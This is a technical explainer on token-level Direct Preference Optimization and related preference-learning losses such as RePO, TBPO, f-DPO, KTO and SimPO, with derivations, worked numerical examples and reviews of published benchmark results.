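For complete answers to a single prompt, though, the two models make identical predictions. Knox and colleagues note that regret reduces to summed reward when transitions are deterministic and both stretches start in the same state and end in terminal states. Complete answers to the same prompt meet all three conditions. The identity above also holds for any policy μ, not only an optimal one. Zeng and colleagues use the reference model's advantages, which are not regrets in the original sense. An optimal policy's advantages never exceed zero, but in the example c has an advantage of +0.693 under the reference.

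### How the partition function drops out

Solving the formula for π₁ for the Q-function gives

Q_ref(s, z) = beta × log( π₁(z|s) / ref(z|s) ) + beta × log Z(s).

Token-level DPO has one partition function per prefix, whereas DPO has one per prompt. At the first position both prefixes are just the prompt, so the two partition functions cancel. Once the responses diverge, their prefixes differ, and so do their partition functions. We cannot compute these directly because they depend on the unknown Q_ref.

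Subtracting V_ref(s) solves the problem. It is the average of Q_ref(s, z) under the reference, and log Z(s) does not depend on z, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

V_ref(s) = −beta × KL( ref(·|s) ‖ π₁(·|s) ) + beta × log Z(s).

The KL appears because the average of log(π₁/ref) under the reference is minus the forward KL. In the advantage, Q minus V, the two copies of beta × log Z(s) belong to the same prefix and cancel:

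A_ref(s, z) = beta × log( π₁(z|s) / ref(z|s) ) + beta × KL( ref(·|s) ‖ π₁(·|s) ).

The log ratios summed over a response y give its implicit reward. The KL terms sum to its sequential KL, SeqKL(y), where each term is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at one position. The response only determines the prefixes at which these divergences are computed. Each divergence covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that don't appear in y.

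The result is Theorem 4.5 of the TDPO paper:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(d − δ), where δ = beta × SeqKL(y⁻) − beta × SeqKL(y⁺).

Zeng and colleagues write u for the reward gap d. They obtain their first loss by replacing π₁ with the policy being trained and taking the negative logarithm. A second version rescales δ and stops part of its gradient.

The formula holds in the example. The reward of ac exceeds that of bc by 0.693. With a beta of 1, the reward gap d under π₁ is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470, which is too small. The sequential KL is 0.223 for ac and zero for bc, so δ is −0.223 and d − δ is 0.693, which matches the actual difference in reward.

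Two responses that begin with the same k tokens have identical KL terms at their first k + 1 positions, and these terms cancel in δ. When both responses are one token long, the offset is therefore always zero and TDPO is the same as DPO.

### Why a reverse penalty produces a forward KL

The penalty in the objective averages the log ratio under the policy, because it penalizes drift in the policy's own outputs, while V_ref averages the ratio under the reference, because it describes how the reference would continue. The forward KL therefore comes from the value function, not from a second penalty in the objective.

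Zeng and colleagues also explain the term as a baseline that V introduces. Their abstract, however, describes TDPO as adding a forward KL constraint for each token, which the derivation doesn't support. The preferred response's KL raises its score, whereas a constraint would lower it. The forward KL also doesn't make the target policy π₁ mass-covering, because π₁ maximises an objective whose only KL term is the reverse KL.

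At the one-step optimum, the term has a more concrete meaning. Rearranging the formula for V_ref gives

beta × KL( ref(·|s) ‖ π₁(·|s) ) = beta × log Z(s) − V_ref(s).

The right-hand side is zero when every next token is equally valuable, and it grows as their values spread out. For a large beta, it is roughly the variance of Q_ref divided by 2 × beta. After a, the next token determines whether the reward is 1.386 or zero, so the exact term is 0.223 and the approximation is 0.240. After b, the next token makes no difference, so the term is zero. A positive δ at this optimum therefore means that the rejected response had more positions where the choice of token mattered, or positions where it mattered more, rather than measuring how much better the preferred response is.

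δ also depends on response length, because no KL term is negative and a longer response has more of them. If the KL were the same number k at every position, δ would equal beta × k × (|y⁻| − |y⁺|). This is the length offset in R-DPO, with beta × k in place of its coefficient α.

### A token-level derivation without an offset

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, and from the same Bradley-Terry model over summed token rewards. But they use a different Q-function, that of the optimal policy π*, which maximises total reward minus beta times the KL accumulated over the whole response.

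Let V*(s) be the best achievable value of that objective from prefix s onward, and let Q*(s, z) = R(s, z) + V*(s′). (Their own Q* also includes the reference's log-probability, which changes the notation but not the result.) The optimal policy is then

π*(z|s) = ref(z|s) × exp( (Q*(s, z) − V*(s)) / beta ).

For these probabilities to sum to one, V*(s) must equal beta × log Z(s), where Z(s) now uses Q* in place of Q_ref. In other words, the value function is itself the log partition function. Taking logarithms gives

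beta × log( π*(z|s) / ref(z|s) ) = R(s, z) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

Every prefix still has a partition function, but each one appears twice along a response with opposite signs, once as the value of the prefix just reached and once as the normaliser for the next token. The sum therefore leaves only V*(x), which cancels between the two responses and gives the ordinary DPO loss.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also conclude that DPO's log ratio for a single token is an optimal advantage. It equals the token's reward plus a change in value, and adding this change does not alter the optimal policy. A token can therefore have a large log ratio without having earned a large reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) addresses this confusion of advantage with reward in reinforcement learning more generally.

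One formula covers both derivations. Let V(s) be whatever value a derivation assigns to an unfinished response, and let Z(s) be the partition function of the resulting policy. The total reward of a response is then

V(x) + implicit reward + sum over prefixes of ( beta × log Z(s) − V(s) ).

The offset comes entirely from the last sum.

| Source | What follows the next token | V(s) | Left over at each prefix |
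|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Ignored | 0 | beta × log Z(s) |
| Zeng and colleagues | The reference model's continuation | V_ref(s) | beta × KL( ref ‖ π₁ ) |
| Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues | The optimal policy's continuation | V*(s) | 0 |

The row for Zhu and colleagues leaves out the token-level reward weights, which are the main point of their method. Their one-token problem counts only the immediate reward, so the partition functions remain, and Zhu and colleagues need a separate theorem to remove them from the loss. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) instead writes the reward with a single partition function for the whole prompt, which cancels as in DPO. Its token weights change the reward gap without creating an offset.

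### What the assumption does to the target policy

The choice between V_ref and V* also changes the loss's target policy. In the example, the two optimal policies have the same distribution over the second token but different distributions over the first.

| | One-step optimum π₁ | Full optimum π* |
|---|---|---|
| beta = 1: probability of starting with a | 50% | 55.6% |
| beta = 1: average reward | 0.90 | 0.92 |
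| beta = 1: reward minus KL penalty | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| beta = 0.1: probability of starting with a | 50% | 99.8% |
| beta = 0.1: average reward | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| beta = 0.1: reward minus KL penalty | 1.01 | 1.25 |

If the reference writes the second token, a and b are equally good starts, because after a the reference misses the reward half the time. A trained policy would choose c after a far more often, which makes a the better start. Only the full optimum, not the one-step optimum, takes this into account. The two optima differ slightly at a beta of 1, where the policy stays fairly close to the reference anyway, and greatly at the more typical 0.1. At a beta of 0.1, the offset in TDPO's formula also accounts for 0.62 of the 0.69 difference in reward between ac and bc.

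Both policies match the same preference probabilities exactly, each under its own loss. With enough data on every response, DPO recovers π* and TDPO's first loss recovers π₁. Only π₁ fits TDPO's formula. Each token's log ratio plus its KL term must average to zero under the reference, and only one way of dividing a response's reward among its tokens has that property. The offset is therefore correct for the objective Zeng and colleagues chose, but DPO's objective does not require it. Their proof shows improvement over the reference model, but does not show that π₁ is the best policy for the whole response. Real training may reach neither policy, because datasets cover few responses and TDPO's second loss changes the offset.

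### Regret with a different policy for each response

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, prove a result that shows more exactly where TDPO's offset arises. For any policy μ,

Q*(s, z) − Q_μ(s, z) = beta × expected sum of KL( μ ‖ π* ) over the later prefixes,

where μ writes the continuation and Q_μ includes μ's own KL penalty. That penalty is zero when μ is the reference. In the example with a beta of 1, Q*(x, a) is log 2.5, or 0.916, and Q_ref(x, a) is 0.693. The difference is 0.223, which is the forward KL at the prefix after a.

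Now let μ be the reference, and write G(s) for the total forward KL to π* that the reference is expected to accumulate from s onward. The theorem implies

A_ref(s, z) = beta × log( π*(z|s) / ref(z|s) ) + beta × G(s) − beta × G(s′).

Forward KL terms appear here too, but they cancel along the response, leaving only G(x), which is the same for both responses. Scoring responses by the reference's advantages can therefore still give plain DPO. TDPO's offset arises only because Zeng and colleagues connect those advantages to the one-step optimum instead of π*.

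Kim and colleagues also argue that prefix-dependent terms, which cancel when a whole response is a single action, no longer cancel at the level of tokens or steps. This is true with discounting, and also for the partial responses their framework allows, since two of them can stop at prefixes with different values. But the terms do cancel for two complete, undiscounted responses to one prompt, as in the derivation by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues.

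Their own method, regret-based preference optimization (RePO), scores a token by Q_μ(s, z) − V*(s), where μ is the model that generated the response. They argue that people judge a piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what else the writer could have done. According to *SP3O* (2026), the main assumption of regret models is that the evaluator knows or can estimate the advantage function. This is a demanding assumption when the evaluator has read only half a proof.

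The KL terms in RePO no longer cancel, because Q_μ and V* belong to different policies. Its offset is beta times the preferred response's KL minus beta times the rejected one's, the reverse of TDPO's order. The KL also runs from the generating model to the policy, so a response scores lower when the policy is far from the model that generated it. A table in RePO's appendix gives TDPO's offset with the wrong sign and its KL in the wrong direction. Computing RePO's KL terms exactly would require new continuations from every position, so RePO estimates them from the later tokens of the recorded response. If the generating model is unknown, a simpler version uses only the policy's average log-probability on those tokens.

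Kim and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 16,000 pairs written by four Qwen models. RePO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 55.1%, against 32.9% for DPO and 18.0% for TDPO. KTO, which learns from responses marked good or bad and has no regret term, reached 52.3% and beat RePO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. The gain over DPO is therefore weak evidence that the regret term in particular helps. In their mathematics experiments, they tuned only RePO and gave it a learning rate ten times that of the other methods, so those comparisons provide little evidence about the objective.

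### One comparison per token

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, keep TDPO's one-token objective and its formulas for Q_ref and A_ref, but replace the preference model. They object that TDPO still fits a Bradley-Terry model to whole responses, which leaves the best choice at each prefix implicit. With unlimited data this would not matter, because TDPO's formula already determines the policy at every prefix. It matters more with ordinary datasets, where one label has to inform hundreds of token choices.

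Their method, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), assumes a separate Bradley-Terry comparison at each position, between the next token of the preferred response and the next token of the rejected one. If advantages serve as the scores, the log odds at one position are

beta × (log ratio of the preferred token − log ratio of the rejected token) − beta × (KL at the rejected prefix − KL at the preferred prefix).

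This is exactly one position's share of d − δ. TDPO adds up these shares and applies one logistic loss to the total, whereas TBPO applies a loss at each position and averages the losses over the length of the shorter response. Nguyen and colleagues explain the KL difference as a correction for comparing tokens that follow different prefixes, which would be zero if the prefixes were the same. A second version uses Q-values as scores, so the partition functions remain, and a small added network learns to predict them.

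The token-level model also has a problem, because the two responses' probabilities of winning can add up to less than 1. Nguyen and colleagues define the probability that one response beats another as the product of its probabilities of winning at each position. With two positions and an 80% chance at each, the first response wins with probability 0.64 and the second with probability 0.04. These add up to 0.68 because the definition leaves out the cases where each response wins one position. The loss counts the preferred response's token as the winner at each position it compares, although a real label does not require the preferred response to be better at every token.

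TBPO still scored higher on average than DPO and TDPO in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Across six general benchmarks with a Mistral 7B model, its two versions averaged 61.0 and 60.7, against 59.3 for DPO and 58.4 for TDPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they averaged 70.4 and 70.5, against 66.2 for DPO and 67.9 for TDPO. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the near tie between the two versions to the loss they share, and say that the method of estimating the correction makes little difference.

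## How token-level DPO's offset acts during training

Zeng and colleagues designed TDPO to address an imbalance they observed in DPO. When they trained GPT-2 Large with DPO on film-review continuations, sequential KL grew on both preferred and rejected responses, but much faster on the rejected ones. They conclude that DPO controls divergence poorly on rejected responses and that the model loses some diversity as a result. They expect TDPO's offset δ to correct the imbalance. Whether it does depends on the gradient, because training changes both δ and the reward gap d.

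"Token-level Direct Preference Optimization" suggests that DPO's reverse KL penalty may cause the imbalance between preferred and rejected responses. The softmax offers a simpler explanation. It turns the model's raw score for each token, called a logit, into a probability. If a token has probability p, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p. This factor shrinks toward zero as DPO makes a preferred token more likely, and grows toward one as DPO makes a rejected token less likely. Both responses in a pair have the same gradient weight, so the rejected side keeps moving after the preferred side has slowed down.

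### Weight and direction in TDPO1

The first version of the method, TDPO1, minimises

−log σ(d − δ), where δ = beta × SeqKL(y⁻) − beta × SeqKL(y⁺).

Because δ depends on the policy, a step of gradient descent moves the model along

σ(δ − d) × ( ∇d − ∇δ ).

The first factor is the gradient weight. When the rejected side has drifted further from the reference than the chosen side, δ is positive and the weight is larger than DPO's, so training on the pair continues for longer. A fixed positive margin has the same effect, and it pushes the model away from the reference. Anything that keeps the model close to the reference must therefore come from the second factor, the gradient's direction.

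The ∇d part raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, as in DPO. The −∇δ part lowers the sequential KL on y⁻ and raises it on y⁺, so TDPO1 limits drift on the rejected response and encourages it on the preferred one.

The direction of the update is simpler in logits. For a preferred token, DPO pushes the token's own logit up by 1 − π(token) and the logit of every other token z down by π(z). The gradient of the forward KL with respect to the logit of z is π(z) − ref(z). Adding this to DPO's push cancels the policy's probabilities, leaving a push of 1 − ref(token) on the token itself and −ref(z) on the others. For a rejected token, the signs are reversed. The reference alone therefore fixes TDPO1's direction in logit space, and only the weight changes during training. The push on a rejected token no longer grows as the token becomes rare, but the push on a preferred token no longer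 fades as the token becomes nearly certain.

The offset has no effect on the first step. When the policy equals the reference, every KL term is zero and at its minimum, so δ and its gradient are both zero and TDPO1 makes the same update as DPO.

### TDPO2's stop-gradient and alpha

Zeng and colleagues noticed that TDPO1 raises KL on the preferred response. They say that this speeds up training, but they prefer stability, so their second version removes it. TDPO2 minimises

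−log σ(d − α × δ₂), where δ₂ = beta × SeqKL(y⁻) − sg( beta × SeqKL(y⁺) ).

Here sg is a stop-gradient, so the preferred response's KL still affects the gradient weight but training does not try to change it. The number α scales the whole offset, and its default is 0.5. The value of δ₂ always equals δ. Only the direction differs, and it is now

∇d − α × beta × ∇SeqKL(y⁻).

Token-level DPO's gradient has the same direction as DPO's on the preferred response, but on the rejected response the offset adds a pull toward the reference model. The gradient weight scales this pull, so it fades once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, whereas a separate KL penalty would not.

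TDPO2 also differs from TDPO1 when two responses share their opening tokens. The KL terms at those positions cancel completely in TDPO1, but in TDPO2 they cancel only in the loss value, because the stop-gradient removes one of the two copies from the gradient. The remaining copy pulls the policy toward the reference at every shared position, including the first. For one-token responses, TDPO2 therefore has the same loss value as DPO, but its update keeps the policy closer to the reference.

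### A two-token example

Suppose there are only two tokens, a and b, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5 everywhere, and beta is 1. The preferred response is "a a" and the rejected one is "b b". Partway through training, the policy gives a and b probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at the first position and after a first token of a. After a first token of b, it gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The policy has therefore moved further from the reference along the rejected response than along the preferred one, as in the DPO runs of Zeng and colleagues.

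The policy gives "a a" a probability of 0.36 and "b b" a probability of 0.08, against 0.25 for each under the reference. This gives

- d = log(0.36/0.25) − log(0.08/0.25) = 1.504
- SeqKL(a a) = 0.020 + 0.020 = 0.041
- SeqKL(b b) = 0.020 + 0.223 = 0.244
- δ = 0.203

The gradient weight is 0.182 for DPO, 0.214 for TDPO1, and 0.197 for TDPO2 with α = 0.5. The full update is each weight multiplied by its direction. The next table lists the resulting push on the log odds of a over b after each prefix.

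| Prefix | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 0.182 | 0.214 | 0.188 |
| The prompt and a (preferred side) | 0.073 | 0.107 | 0.079 |
| The prompt and b (rejected side) | 0.145 | 0.107 | 0.128 |

DPO pushes twice as hard on the rejected side as on the preferred side. TDPO1 pushes equally on both, 26% less than DPO on the rejected side and 47% more on the preferred side. TDPO2 reduces the push on the rejected side by 12% and raises it on the preferred side by 9%, with the increase coming entirely from the larger weight.

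TDPO1 regulates the difference between the two KL terms, not their total. Suppose the policy also gives (0.8, 0.2) after a. Both responses now have a sequential KL of 0.244, so δ is zero and the TDPO1 loss equals the DPO loss. The two losses would still be equal if both sides had drifted ten times as far. However, TDPO1's direction on the preferred side is 0.5 where DPO's is 0.2, so TDPO1 still encourages drift there. TDPO2's offset is also zero, but its gradient still pulls the rejected side back. Like TDPO1, it does not limit drift on the preferred side.

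### When the restraint reverses

On the rejected side, TDPO's larger weight and gentler direction have opposing effects, and the effect of the weight can be larger. In the original example, if training has reduced the probability of b after a first token of b to 0.01, the reward gap is 4.50 and δ is 1.59. DPO's weight has then fallen to 0.011, while TDPO1's is 0.052, nearly five times as large. TDPO1's direction is about half the size of DPO's, so its push on the rejected side is 0.026, compared with 0.011 for DPO and 0.018 for TDPO2. Both versions of TDPO therefore move the rejected response further from the reference than DPO would.

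Once the reward gap is large, the offset in TDPO1 multiplies the weight by roughly exp(δ). In this example the direction can shrink by at most half, so the offset enlarges the update instead of restraining it when δ is somewhat above log 2, or 0.69. At a beta of 0.1, this requires the sequential KL of the two responses to differ by about 7. Two-token responses would rarely differ by that much, but responses of several hundred tokens could. TDPO's restraint should therefore be most reliable early in training and weakest on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

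A larger α strengthens the pull, but above 1 it also puts a floor under some rejected tokens. Take a rejected token to which the reference gives probability p, and suppose that the policy can set each prefix separately. If α × p is greater than 1, the score d − α × δ₂ stops improving when the policy has lowered the token to

( α × p − 1 ) / ( α − 1 ).

With p = 0.9, the floor is 0.7 at α = 1.5, 0.8 at α = 2 and 0.875 at α = 5. At α = 5, even a token with p = 0.5 cannot go below 0.375. At α = 1 or less, no token has a floor. Much of ordinary text consists of tokens that are very predictable to a language model, so a high α would leave little room to learn from rejected responses.

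### The film-review and dialogue experiments

Zeng and colleagues repeated the original DPO film-review test with beta set to 0.1. Both versions of TDPO reached a better reward–KL frontier than DPO, and TDPO2's was better than TDPO1's. With TDPO2, they tried α at 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, and the higher values made the reward difficult to optimise. TDPO2 kept KL more balanced between preferred and rejected responses, while TDPO1 tended to raise it on the preferred ones, as the gradient calculation predicts.

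This frontier uses a single value of beta for DPO, whereas the original DPO experiment used four. Changing beta also changes how fast and how far the model drifts, so part of TDPO's advantage could come from behaving like DPO with a better beta. *SparsePO* (2024) introduces a method that masks the reward and KL terms of selected tokens, and it includes TDPO1 in a similar comparison. There, TDPO1 and SimPO allowed larger KL and reached higher reward, while DPOP, a variant that penalises any fall in the preferred response's probability, kept both low. That result fits TDPO1's gradient better than it fits a description of TDPO1 as a constraint.

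In their second set of experiments, Zeng and colleagues used Anthropic's HH dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses to make a reference model, then trained it with four methods. They measured diversity as predictive entropy over 25 sampled responses per prompt.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
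| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

TDPO1 has nearly the same accuracy as DPO and much higher entropy. TDPO2 is 7 points more accurate than TDPO1 and has slightly higher entropy. TDPO2 both adds the stop-gradient and halves the offset, so the comparison doesn't show which change improved accuracy. Running TDPO2 at α = 1 on the same data would separate the two effects.

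The accuracy measure is also unclear. Zeng and colleagues describe it as the accuracy of generated responses relative to the preferred completions, but don't say what makes a generated response correct. It may be the usual training metric, the share of test pairs on which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. In that case the result depends on whether TDPO's score includes the KL terms. A pair with d = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 counts as correct without them, because d is positive, but as wrong with them, because d is less than δ.

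Win rates measure quality more directly. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO and both versions of TDPO won at least half of their comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses at a sampling temperature of 0.75. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions in eight subject areas, TDPO2 had a higher win rate than the fine-tuned model, PPO, DPO and TDPO1. The models tested on MT-Bench were the same Pythia models trained on single-turn dialogue, so all of the original evidence for TDPO comes from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

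### Forward KL in f-DPO and KL in KTO

The f-DPO row shows what happens when forward KL replaces reverse KL in DPO's objective. Wang, Jiang and colleagues introduced f-DPO in *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which generalises DPO to a family of divergences. With forward KL, solving the objective for the reward gives −beta × ref(y|x)/π(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. The loss for a pair is

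−log σ( beta × ref(y⁻|x)/π(y⁻|x) − beta × ref(y⁺|x)/π(y⁺|x) ).

f-DPO changes the score itself and adds no offset. With a beta of 0.1, making the preferred response more likely can widen the gap between the scores by at most 0.1. Making the rejected response 100 times less likely widens it by 9.9, which reduces the gradient weight to about 0.00005. Under DPO, the same change produces a gap of 0.46 and leaves the weight at 0.39. A factor of 100 is a small change for a response of many tokens, so f-DPO stops training on a pair very early.

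If Zeng and colleagues used their default beta of 0.1 here, the f-DPO model probably stayed close to the reference, which would explain its low accuracy and high entropy. TDPO1's entropy is almost the same as f-DPO's. The table gives no entropy for the reference model, so we can't tell whether TDPO preserved diversity that DPO removed or added more. Preservation seems more likely.

KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead uses KL to set a reference point with which it compares each implicit reward. The reference point is beta times an estimate of the reverse KL between the policy and the reference model. As the policy drifts, the reference point rises, and a good response needs a higher implicit reward to count as a gain. Training does not differentiate through the reference point. KTO uses one estimate for all responses in a batch, so the estimate would cancel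 in a pairwise loss, as the partition function does in DPO. TDPO's KL terms do not cancel because they differ between the two responses.

### The cost of KL over the whole vocabulary

DPO needs only the probability that each model assigns to each token in the response. TDPO needs both models' full next-token distributions at every position. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so for a sequence of 2,048 tokens each model produces about 260 million numbers, or half a gigabyte at 16-bit precision. The models also compute these numbers under DPO, but DPO can discard most of the reference model's output immediately.

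With DPO, developers can also run the reference model once in advance and store a single log-probability per response. Storing the equivalent for TDPO would take up to half a gigabyte per response, so in practice the reference model has to stay in memory throughout training.

The sample code in the TDPO paper sums the KL over the vocabulary but does not then sum the results over the positions of a response. Copied literally, it gives a separate logistic loss at each position, which resembles TBPO more than the stated TDPO loss.

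### TDPO as a baseline in later work

Researchers who later ran TDPO on larger models mostly found little or no advantage over DPO. The most informative test is in *T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a method that guides DPO with token-level rewards. The paper tests both versions of TDPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with settings tuned within the recommended range. The first two columns of results show win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length correction, and the last shows the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries.

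| Model and method | Length-controlled (%) | Uncorrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, DPO | 47.0 | 46.0 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3, TDPO1 | 45.4 | 37.4 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3, TDPO2 | 43.2 | 40.2 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 2, DPO | 68.9 | 66.9 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2, TDPO1 | 66.5 | 56.6 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 2, TDPO2 | 64.3 | 59.3 | 55.7 |

Both versions score lower than DPO on every measure. TDPO1 comes within about 2 points of DPO on the length-controlled score but falls 9 to 10 points behind on the uncorrected score. The judge tends to favour longer answers, so TDPO1 probably produced shorter ones, which would fit the resemblance between δ and R-DPO's length offset. TDPO2 shows a weaker form of the same pattern, as the gap between its two scores lies between those of TDPO1 and DPO.

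Zhu and colleagues found that TDPO performed very similarly to DPO on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Across their five settings, TDPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was between 1.0 point lower and 1.1 points higher than DPO's. The differences on MT-Bench were larger, ranging from −3.8 to +1.5 points. These results are weak evidence about the offset's effect, because they ran TDPO with the same settings as DPO and a KL scale of only 0.01. If that scale is α, their offset was one fiftieth of the default, so TDPO should score nearly the same as DPO.

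*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method that weights tokens by their estimated importance, reports slightly better results for TDPO than for DPO. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on two preference datasets and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the answers to harmful requests. With PKU-SafeRLHF, 81.2% of answers were safe for DPO, 82.3% for TDPO and 85.5% for KTO. With Anthropic's HH data, the shares were 63.3%, 64.8% and 65.8%. In direct comparisons with DPO, TDPO won 51.1% and 53.2% of the time on the two datasets respectively.

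Their results for LLaMA 2 7B are less reliable. On both datasets, TDPO and the prompt-based version of TIS-DPO have the same scores on every measure except the win rate against DPO. Two different methods are unlikely to agree on eight scores, so this may be a copying error.

The remaining comparisons are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found that TDPO did worse than DPO on Mistral 7B and better on Llama 3. They took TDPO's hyperparameters from the official implementation or the original paper, including a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, about seven times the rate that Zhu and colleagues used for their 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Settings that suit a 2.8-billion-parameter model may not suit a larger one. Wu and colleagues, whose method also uses a margin that depends on the policy, report that TDPO in its original form did poorly on Llama 3.

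### The same KL terms with the opposite sign

TIS-DPO has an offset of its own, which Liu and colleagues call η. They measure a token's advantage against the policy's average choice, where TDPO uses the reference model's. The KL that appears is therefore a reverse KL, and it lowers a response's score:

η = beta × weighted SeqKL(y⁺) − beta × weighted SeqKL(y⁻).

Drift on the preferred response now makes the loss harder to satisfy, and drift on the rejected response makes it easier. In the two-token example with every token weight set to 1, η is −0.173, while TDPO's δ is +0.203. The gradient weight is 0.158, below DPO's 0.182.

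Liu and colleagues found that reversing these KL terms had almost no effect, which suggests that the terms matter little in practice. When they removed η from their best method on LLaMA 2, the share of safe answers fell from 96.7% to 95.3%. When they set every token weight to 1, which reduces the method to DPO with an offset of η, the share was 74.9%, against 74.4% for DPO. They compare η to the δ in TDPO1 and say that it slightly speeds up optimisation without affecting the final result.

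CHiP, a method for reducing hallucinations in models that describe images, borrows TDPO2's term directly. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, take it out of the logistic function and add it to the loss as a separate term with a weight of 0.1:

sg( beta × SeqKL(y⁺) ) − beta × SeqKL(y⁻).

This term equals −δ₂, so minimising it raises the KL on the rejected response, whereas TDPO2 lowers it. Because the term sits outside the logistic function, it also keeps its full strength on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and it has no lower limit. Either the equation has a sign error that is absent from CHiP's code, or CHiP, intentionally or not, pushes the model away from the reference on hallucinated text.

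CHiP's ablation therefore cannot count as support for TDPO2 until someone settles the sign. With LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method hallucinated in 4.9% of responses on Object HalBench, which tests whether descriptions mention objects absent from the image. The rate was 6.1% without the KL term and 11.0% with plain DPO. The benchmark has 300 instances, so the KL term accounts for a difference of only three or four responses. Removing CHiP's extra reward for corrected phrases raised the rate more, to 8.6%.

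## A constant margin: SimPO and its relatives

Unlike TDPO, whose offset varies with the pair and the state of the model, SimPO subtracts the same positive constant from every pair's score difference throughout training. It computes those scores without a reference model. The constant raises the gradient weight on every pair, so only something other than the margin can keep a SimPO model near its starting point.

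### The reward and the required difference per token

SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token,

a(y) = log π(y|x) / |y|,

and the loss for one pair is

−log σ( beta × (a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)) − γ ).

The reward is beta × a(y), and the constant γ is the target margin. Meng and colleagues chose this score because a model generates text from its own probabilities, without using a reference model. They found that among the training pairs a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, almost half had a lower average log-probability for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

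The average also corrects for length. Each extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so a loss based on totals would have to inflate the probability of long text whenever the preferred response is the longer one. Dividing by length also changes the scale of beta. SimPO uses values of 2 to 10 and DPO uses 0.01 to 0.1, but for a 200-token response, a SimPO beta of 2 multiplies the total log-probability by only 0.01.

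The table gives the settings Meng and colleagues used. For the "Base" models, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on public chat data and then used an existing preference dataset. For the "Instruct" models, they took a finished chat model and built the pairs from its responses. Version 0.2 uses a stronger scoring model to label the pairs.

| Starting model | beta | γ | γ/beta | Probability ratio per token |
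|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.35 |

The ratio γ/β is the difference in average log-probability per token at which a pair's gradient weight falls to one half. The last column converts this difference into a ratio of probabilities. On Mistral-Base, the weight falls to one half when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 2.23 times as high for the preferred response as for the rejected one. If both responses have 200 tokens, the preferred response must then be about 10⁶⁹ times as likely as the rejected one. For Mistral-Instruct, which has a small margin, the factor at the same length is 26 billion.

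These factors describe the policy's own probabilities, not a change from the reference. The starting model may already have part of the difference, or may favour the rejected response. DPO starts every pair at a weight of 0.5, whereas a SimPO pair with equal average log-probabilities starts at 0.83 on Mistral-Base and 0.57 on Mistral-Instruct.

Raising the probability of the preferred response may also not be enough to reach a large margin. Suppose both responses start with a geometric mean token probability of 0.5. Making the preferred response certain would create a log-probability difference of only 0.69 per token, so the model can reach a margin of 0.80 only by making the rejected response less likely.

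### Separating the margin from length normalisation

Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's components one at a time, and later added each one to DPO. The figures are length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
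| DPO with a constant margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The margin adds 4.7 points on Mistral-Base but only 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct, which is about equal to the reported standard deviation of the uncorrected win rates. The margin chosen for Mistral-Instruct was already small, so removing it changes the loss little. Without a margin, SimPO still beats DPO on both models.

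Length normalisation matters more than the margin. Without it, the Mistral-Base model wrote answers that were about 26% longer and contained long, repetitive passages. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability rose from 0.34 to 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO. Part of the drop in win rate could come from the scale of the loss, though. Unless Meng and colleagues also reduced beta, the loss without normalisation is hundreds of times steeper for responses of a few hundred tokens.

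Adding a constant margin to DPO made no difference on Mistral-Base and lowered the score on Mistral-Instruct by 3.8 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that the reference model already gives DPO a margin for each pair. That can only be part of the explanation, because this margin is often negative and so cannot have the same effect as a constant that is always positive.

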